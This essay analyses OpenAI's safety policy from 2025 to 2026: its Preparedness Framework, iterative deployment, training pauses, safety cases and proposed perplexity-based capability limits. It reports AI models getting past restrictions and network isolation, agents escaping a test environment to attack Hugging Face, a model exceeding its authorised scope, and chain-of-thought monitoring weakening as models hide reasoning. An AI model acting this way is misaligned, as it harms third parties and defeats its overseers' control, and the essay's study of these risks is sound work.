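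Mowshowitz thought the second condition would take effect far too late, because OpenAI could confirm it only after several months, when its models might already be much more powerful. He acknowledged that he had been told this condition was a backup. OpenAI called it a lagging indicator and the superhuman scientist a leading one. OpenAI also required extra safeguards for models it expected to become Critical, so it did not have to wait for either condition to be met. But it set no numerical test for the superhuman scientist, and its forecasts of which models would become Critical would again be least reliable if capability jumped.

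The new definition may also allow more automation than the old one. Under the 2023 framework, a model that found a twofold improvement in efficiency on its own could count as Critical. Under the 2025 framework, the same model might be rated only High, unless it was superhuman or progress had become five times as fast. For models rated High, OpenAI required strong protection against theft, but no further safeguards for self-improvement before release. Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI could therefore sell access to such a model.

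### What if a rival releases a dangerous model?

The 2025 framework lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also conclude that the reduction would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

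The framework allows OpenAI to adjust the level of safeguards, but all the conditions still apply. Goldman and Kahn overstated this when they wrote that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a competitor had already released a similar one. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told them that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause as a sign that competition mattered more to the company than safety.

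The reasoning behind the clause is strongest for misuse. If anyone can already download a rival's model and use it to plan cyberattacks, OpenAI may prevent few attacks by refusing the same requests. The reasoning is much weaker for a model that might escape human control, because a rival's poorly controlled model does not make OpenAI's model any less likely to escape, and two such models may be more dangerous than one.

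### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

OpenAI first treated a model as High capability as a precaution in July 2025. The model was ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and OpenAI was concerned about biological and chemical threats. In February 2026, OpenAI took the same precaution in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It did not have conclusive evidence that either model had reached the High threshold.

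OpenAI treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It described this practice in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union and had published by May 2026. The framework explains that some tests can show that a model is below a threshold, but that failing to show this does not prove the model has crossed it.

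This rule makes sense if progress is gradual. When each model is slightly more capable than the last, there may be no obvious moment when one becomes dangerous, and tests will be inconclusive for a while. If OpenAI waited for proof, it would release at least one dangerous model without adequate safeguards. The rule puts part of the burden of proof on OpenAI, as Leike had wanted in 2022, and works against the attitude that Brundage feared the company was adopting in 2025.

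In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model because it was unsure of the danger. When it was unsure about ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, it added safeguards and released them anyway. This approach lets OpenAI keep learning from how people use its models, but it works only if the safeguards are good enough. A model at the Critical level would be harder to manage because it would need safeguards during development too. In 2025, OpenAI promised to update its framework before any model reached that level.

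The legal framework is also broader in some ways. It covers incidents in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a threshold far below the one the Preparedness Framework uses to define severe harm. It also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from its own framework a year earlier. But OpenAI described its work on manipulation as exploratory and still thought monitoring for manipulation after release might be better than testing for it beforehand.

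### The principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026, Altman wrote in *Our principles* that OpenAI had been nervous about releasing GPT-2 because it was not sure how the model would affect society. He called this "a misplaced worry" in retrospect, but said it had led the company to discover iterative deployment, one of the most important things it had figured out.

Altman's account differs from the one OpenAI gave in 2025. He did not attribute the caution to a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly, and he presented the GPT-2 release as the origin of iterative deployment. On both points he was closer to Brundage, who had said the release foreshadowed that policy.

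OpenAI had mostly used iterative deployment to find and fix faults in its models. Altman now also wanted society to use the time between models to build its own defenses. His examples were medical countermeasures that work against any pathogen and using AI to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. Such defenses would help even if the dangerous model came from another company. Because they take time to build, they depend more than software fixes do on progress being slow enough.

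He wrote of this effort, "We do not mean this as our only safety strategy." OpenAI also had to make its systems safe and continue its alignment research. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* described iterative deployment as one part of a broader approach. The March 2025 page had also listed other safety methods, so this clarified OpenAI's position more than it reversed it.

In the principles, Altman wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". The 2025 page had left this idea out, though he had written about coordinated slowdowns in 2023. He did not specify in either the 2023 text or the principles what would trigger a slowdown, or what OpenAI would do if others refused to take part.

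Altman also expected AI's emergent behaviors to become "increasingly difficult to predict", which weakens the case for learning from one model how to make the next one safe. He nevertheless proposed to deal with the uncertainty by advancing carefully, releasing models in steps and learning from them. If he is right, OpenAI will need to rely more on tests of each new model and less on its experience with earlier ones.

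Altman also wanted to give AI to as many people as possible so that a few companies would not control superintelligence, a reason that had little to do with safety testing. The Decoder pointed out that he did not propose a variety of competing providers, so OpenAI could remain a central supplier while claiming to spread power. Altman's reason for wide release would apply whether AGI arrived gradually or suddenly, though a sudden arrival might strengthen it because the first company to build AGI would have a larger lead.

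OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The principles mention working with other AGI efforts but do not repeat this promise. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, Desmarais concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside and had become less focused on AGI.

The omission alone does not show that OpenAI withdrew the promise. Altman did not write that the principles replaced the charter. In late June 2026, two months after he published them, OpenAI still had the full charter on its website and introduced it as the principles it uses to carry out its mission. The promise therefore remained official policy. Neither document specifies who would decide that a rival was close enough to AGI, or safe enough, for OpenAI to stop.

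## Has OpenAI relied less on iterative deployment since July 2026?

Since July 2026, OpenAI has relied less on public release to find out how its most capable models fail, because some of them caused trouble before any customer could use them. It paused training twice, held back a model it had planned to launch, and called for evidence of safety before frontier training continues. It also proposed that leading developers stop at agreed capability levels until they can show adequate safeguards, but it didn't say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it. OpenAI still defends iterative deployment, however, and by mid-November it had released a later model from the same line as the one it held back.

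### Two failures before release

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim in geometry. The company had built the model to work alone for very long periods, and let some staff use it under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when the model met a restriction, it often kept trying and sometimes got past it, whereas earlier models usually gave up and returned to the user.

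In one test, OpenAI told the model to share its results only on the company's Slack. The test's public instructions were to post results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model followed those instead, getting around limits on outside access. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other researchers had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries cited it. The leak seems to have done no harm, but OpenAI could not undo it, even though the model itself had never left the company.

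OpenAI's tests before internal use had not captured this behavior. Many of its controls also checked one action at a time, which works poorly for a model that acts for hours or days. For example, an employee may be allowed to open a confidential file, copy text and send email, but not to copy text from that file and email it to a stranger.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can stop it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This was a fairly easy test, since OpenAI had designed the safeguards after studying such failures. OpenAI restored limited access and reported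 no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

OpenAI concluded that the experience confirmed the value of iterative deployment, because no fixed set of tests can cover everything a model might do. But OpenAI had deployed the model to its own staff, so it did not need a public release to learn this.

The company published this defense on 20 July. On the same day, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), it found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that month. The agents had escaped from an isolated test environment. According to Exame's summary of METR's investigation, about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorized channel and about 700 took part in the break-in. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the incident that developers should not rely on isolation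 alone to contain highly capable models.

The long-running model still fits OpenAI's argument for learning from deployment, because the company learned from a few users and corrected the model before giving it to more. The Hugging Face incident fits much less well, because it happened during testing, which is supposed to make later deployment safe, and the victim was another company that had not agreed to take part.

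A policy of learning from release makes most sense if outsiders face little risk until customers get the model. Once a model can break out of a test, keeping it private protects outsiders only as well as the developer's own security does. Delaying release for more testing can even increase the danger, because the model spends longer running inside OpenAI.

The incident does support one part of the continuous view, Barak's expectation that smaller disasters would come before any catastrophe. His critics had doubted that AI systems would often try something drastic and get caught. In this case, hundreds of agents broke into another company, investigators reconstructed much of what they did, and OpenAI still had time to change its practices.

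### Pauses and releases from August to November

On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites this evidence and the Hugging Face incident as the two developments that underscored the growing risks.

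By then the company had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the largest planned run remained on hold while OpenAI trained smaller models and checked its safeguards. A significant amount of other work on Astra also had to wait until OpenAI moved it to more secure systems.

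PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI's explanation that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable. The March 2025 page had mostly discussed what OpenAI could learn once people were using a model, but the company was now slowing down because of what a model might do before release.

The new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. If it flagged a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. Otherwise, OpenAI expected them to pause the work, Help Net Security reported.

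OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 1 September it designated Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level, and it began releasing the model two days later. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as at release.

OpenAI restricted Astra's release in two ways. According to its *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), a limited set of organizations got the model first, with paying ChatGPT users to follow over the next few days, and the public version refused advanced cybersecurity requests. Only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber abilities, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). This resembles the 2025 plan to give some risky models only to trusted users. OpenAI could still learn from how millions of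 people used the rest of Astra, but it would learn less about how criminals might use the abilities it withheld.

The second pause came less than three weeks later. On 20 September a research model in training got past OpenAI's network isolation and gained limited access to the internet. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI responded by halting training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, instead connected the pause to incidents that summer involving US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

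OpenAI had announced the pause by 25 September. If it lasted 11 days, it ended between 1 and 6 October, depending on whether the count starts with the incident or the announcement.

Eleven days is a short time even at the current pace of AI. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by only about 7% in 11 days. The pause gave OpenAI time to repair a specific weakness, but little time for new alignment research. IT之家 reported that the company has also built a system called Control Room, which can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of a command. This makes future pauses easier to begin, but someone still has to notice that one is needed.

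Before the end of September, OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model had done worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Exame cited. Reuters added that the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorized (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

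When OpenAI was unsure how dangerous ChatGPT agent was in 2025, it added safeguards and released the model. That approach works less well for the problem OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra. Releasing a model only to trusted customers reduces the risk of misuse, but even an honest customer cannot prevent harm from a model that exceeds its instructions while nobody is watching.

However, OpenAI kept releasing models. Its *Safety* page lists a safety addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra from 26 October and the introduction of GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were also available by 19 November. That was less than eight weeks after the report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have fixed the problem in that time. Mowshowitz wrote that initial user feedback was unpromising, but that it was still very early.

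The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that criticized OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading companies for continuing to release advanced models despite public calls to slow down. According to the report, this raised questions about how the companies' safety commitments would affect their actions.

### Safety cases before training

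On 28 September, OpenAI proposed a change that could have a more lasting effect than either pause. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated next step. OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, how a company operates, and how it investigates incidents in which a model acts against its developers' intentions.

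Suppose a company wants to continue training a model that already writes excellent code. It might argue that the model cannot reach the internet, that a monitor reads all its actions, and that staff can stop the run quickly. It would need evidence for each claim, such as the results of repeated attempts to break out. The argument has to hold during training, so the company cannot wait for evidence from customers' use of the model.

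OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It thought they would be hard to make as rigorous as safety cases for aircraft or nuclear plants, because AI shows new and complex behavior at each level of capability. Developers can't calculate what a stronger model will do the way engineers can calculate how a wing will respond to more weight, so a safety case for one model may be of limited use for the next.

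Altman took a similar position that month at the United Nations Security Council. According to The Tribune, he said developers should not train AI systems unless they could make a strong case that the systems would remain under human control. The safety-case proposal is much closer to Leike's 2022 rule, which put the burden of proof on developers, than to the attitude Brundage feared in 2025. It also applies earlier, during training. It is less clear what OpenAI would accept as a strong case.

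### "An Alien Mind"

Pachocki (2026) had explained much of the thinking behind this in *An Alien Mind* on 6 September, three days after Astra's release began. He wrote that early results in mid-2023 had convinced him that OpenAI could greatly improve models by training them to reason. He expected systems over the next few years to bring further jumps in capability at least as large, and to do more and more of the work of developing their successors.

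Pachocki's "jumps" fit a continuous view of AGI rather than the old idea of a single sudden event. He wrote that over several years AI keeps getting more intelligent as developers train it on larger computers. But he called large training runs experiments, admitted that their results sometimes surprise OpenAI, and thought the results became harder to interpret as the models became more capable. Someone could therefore predict fairly well that the next model will be better without knowing what it will be able to do.

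He considered generalization, or how trained behavior carries over to new situations, the fundamental challenge of alignment. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents followed one limit they had learned, against manipulating people into giving them access, but ignored others that should have stopped the attack.

Pachocki described two ways to train for better generalization, both with weaknesses:

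- Developers can reward a model for following a set of written principles. This works well on average, but can fail in situations that the training did not cover.
- Developers can choose training text that encourages good values. But if they then train the model hard enough on difficult goals, it may learn to find reasons why its values permit whatever achieves the goal.

He saw no satisfactory theory of generalization and doubted that researchers would develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Testing whether alignment had worked was therefore arguably even more important in practice than the methods for producing it. He wrote that Astra was significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but warned that improvements in alignment might not outpace those in general intelligence by enough.

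OpenAI has mainly checked models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before they answer. The company tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that training doesn't directly encourage a model to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reported that reading the chain of thought was becoming less reliable as a check. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise. Models are also getting better at controlling their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down.

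This is also a serious problem for iterative deployment, because a developer can learn from a model's use only if it can see what the model is doing. If each model is slightly more capable and slightly harder to monitor than the last, developers will learn less from each release as the possible harm grows.

Pachocki concluded that developers should scale AI only as far as their confidence in its safety allows. He thought no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He wanted to turn voluntary policies like the Preparedness Framework into widely mandated standards, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common in the meantime.

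Pachocki also took seriously the case for quickly training much smarter models. The strongest argument he saw was that people would need them to defend against other AI, for example by securing critical computer systems. He wrote that this kind of defense would be a primary focus of OpenAI's deployments. This reason for releasing models differs from the one OpenAI emphasized in 2025 because a hospital that uses Astra to find holes in its software becomes safer even if OpenAI learns nothing from it.

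The essay also shows how competition limits OpenAI's caution. Pachocki did not think greatly accelerating AI research was right for the field as a whole, especially in the short term. But OpenAI was still working toward recursive self-improvement, because he believed it was the only way to stay at the frontier. He wrote that the company would unilaterally withhold further scaling if necessary, but he did not say at what level of capability it would do so.

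### The limits proposed in November

On 18 November, OpenAI said it would require a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. In the first stage, research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolation. Employees then use the model for practical work, which can require access to the company's code and the wider internet. Finally, OpenAI releases the model to people outside the company. OpenAI acknowledged that its new requirements slow releases.

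A review before internal use requires OpenAI to decide whether a model is ready for its own staff before deciding whether it is ready for customers. The long-running model had been useful enough for employees before it was safe enough for them to use. But the company judges its own evidence. It said only that its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, with oversight from a board committee.

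Four days later, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposed that all leading developers agree on a capability limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to exceed it until they reach a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

OpenAI measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a fixed sample of the company's own code that it keeps out of training. It reports the logarithm of perplexity. With natural logarithms, which are standard, this converts into the typical probability that the model gives to the correct token:

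typical probability = e^(−log-perplexity)

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Not yet known |

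The probabilities rise by only a few points from row to row, but the abilities in the last column change a lot. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for over a year, and when it switched to the model at about 0.76, it began getting solutions one after another. Pachocki thought AI research could change just as suddenly, with AI producing a wave of discoveries about how to train models as soon as 2027. He expected AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to make the full acceleration safe.

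In 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist described both a steadily improving measure, perplexity, and a "potential step change". He also wrote that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity, and that developers might not yet be testing for the next ones. A company could therefore use a perplexity limit to decide when to stop and investigate, but not to decide which abilities to look for.

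Pachocki listed several weaknesses of the measure. Companies train on different data and test on different text, so their scores are hard to compare. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and as models approach it, smaller reductions in perplexity will correspond to larger increases in intelligence. The score also doesn't reflect improvements made after a model has learned to predict text, including chain-of-thought reasoning.

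The last weakness would have mattered a great deal in recent years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Epoch's capability index rose by 29 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 Pro. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop at a perplexity slightly better than GPT-4's, they could have made nearly all of that progress without reaching the limit.

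Mowshowitz nevertheless thought the measure was highly useful and called on other companies to publish theirs. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought perplexity was a natural basis for limits. Another person at METR, who posts as Tenobrus, was unsure whether it was the right basis but preferred it to computing power, because developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artifact of how the company had measured it. Mowshowitz doubted this but did not rule it out.

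Others focused on whether the proposal would bind anyone. Exame stressed that Pachocki had not announced an agreement between companies or a rule in force, and that the range from 0.68 to 0.70 was a forecast of where new abilities might appear, not the proposed limit. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questioned whether rivals, especially Anthropic and developers who let anyone download their models, would accept a common limit. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic had said it preferred tests of specific capabilities but had not named a concrete alternative measure.

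On 30 November, OpenAI adopted the idea as a company in *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposed that society limit how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes, and relax the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. It also proposed that developers be required to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

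The second principle allows a developer to continue once it has shown that its safeguards are good enough. The first could stop the developer even then, because OpenAI thought people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was vastly beyond their understanding. NDTV Profit reported that Altman expected monitorability and alignment to limit progress in the immediate term, and that he expected the question of how intelligent AI should become to follow soon.

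OpenAI wanted the first threshold to depend on monitorability, or how reliably an overseer can detect unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions. That is a sensible start, because developers must monitor a model to learn from using it. But OpenAI did not say how reliable the monitoring would have to be, so one company might require monitors to catch 80% of unsafe actions and another 99.9%, and both could claim to meet the standard.

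It also did not give a perplexity score for the threshold, name the other evaluations, or say who would decide whether a company had passed. Pachocki had at least suggested possible enforcers in September. OpenAI argued that common standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind, and said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". But it did not promise to stop at the first threshold if its competitors refused to.

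OpenAI had raised the idea of common limits before. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023) suggested that developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grew each year, and proposed an international authority to inspect the most powerful projects. A yearly limit would slow progress but let it continue even if safety research had stalled. The thresholds proposed in 2026 would let a company move quickly between them but make it stop at each one until it had the required evidence. This would tie progress more closely to what developers know about safety, but only if someone independent can judge that evidence.

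### A retreat or an extension?

One can read these changes as a retreat from iterative deployment. In 2025, OpenAI argued that deployment helps safety in a continuous world. By late 2026, it was withholding a model, restricting another and asking for evidence before training could continue. Pachocki's essays and the statement of 30 November rely on monitoring, safety cases and agreed limits, which a company would need even if it never released anything. They do not argue that wider release makes the most capable models safer.

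The other possibility is that OpenAI has extended the policy to earlier stages. It would still expand a model's access in steps and study each one before the next, but it would now start with training and its own employees. OpenAI defended iterative deployment in July after taking this approach with the long-running model. In 2023, Altman wrote that the company would significantly change its deployment plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, and he raised the possibility of independent review before training. The 2026 decisions are consistent with both statements.

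The case for an extension is stronger if iterative deployment is meant to teach OpenAI about its models. Internal use can reveal failures that tests miss, and the company released new models throughout the autumn.

But OpenAI had always given a second reason for gradual release: to let society adapt to each level of capability. Internal deployment doesn't serve that purpose, because employees may work with a model for months while schools, hospitals and governments prepare for the last one released. Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI's chart shows a further gap between GPT-6.2 and its next internal model. Outsiders can learn from the chart that a stronger system exists, but they cannot try it to find out what it would change.
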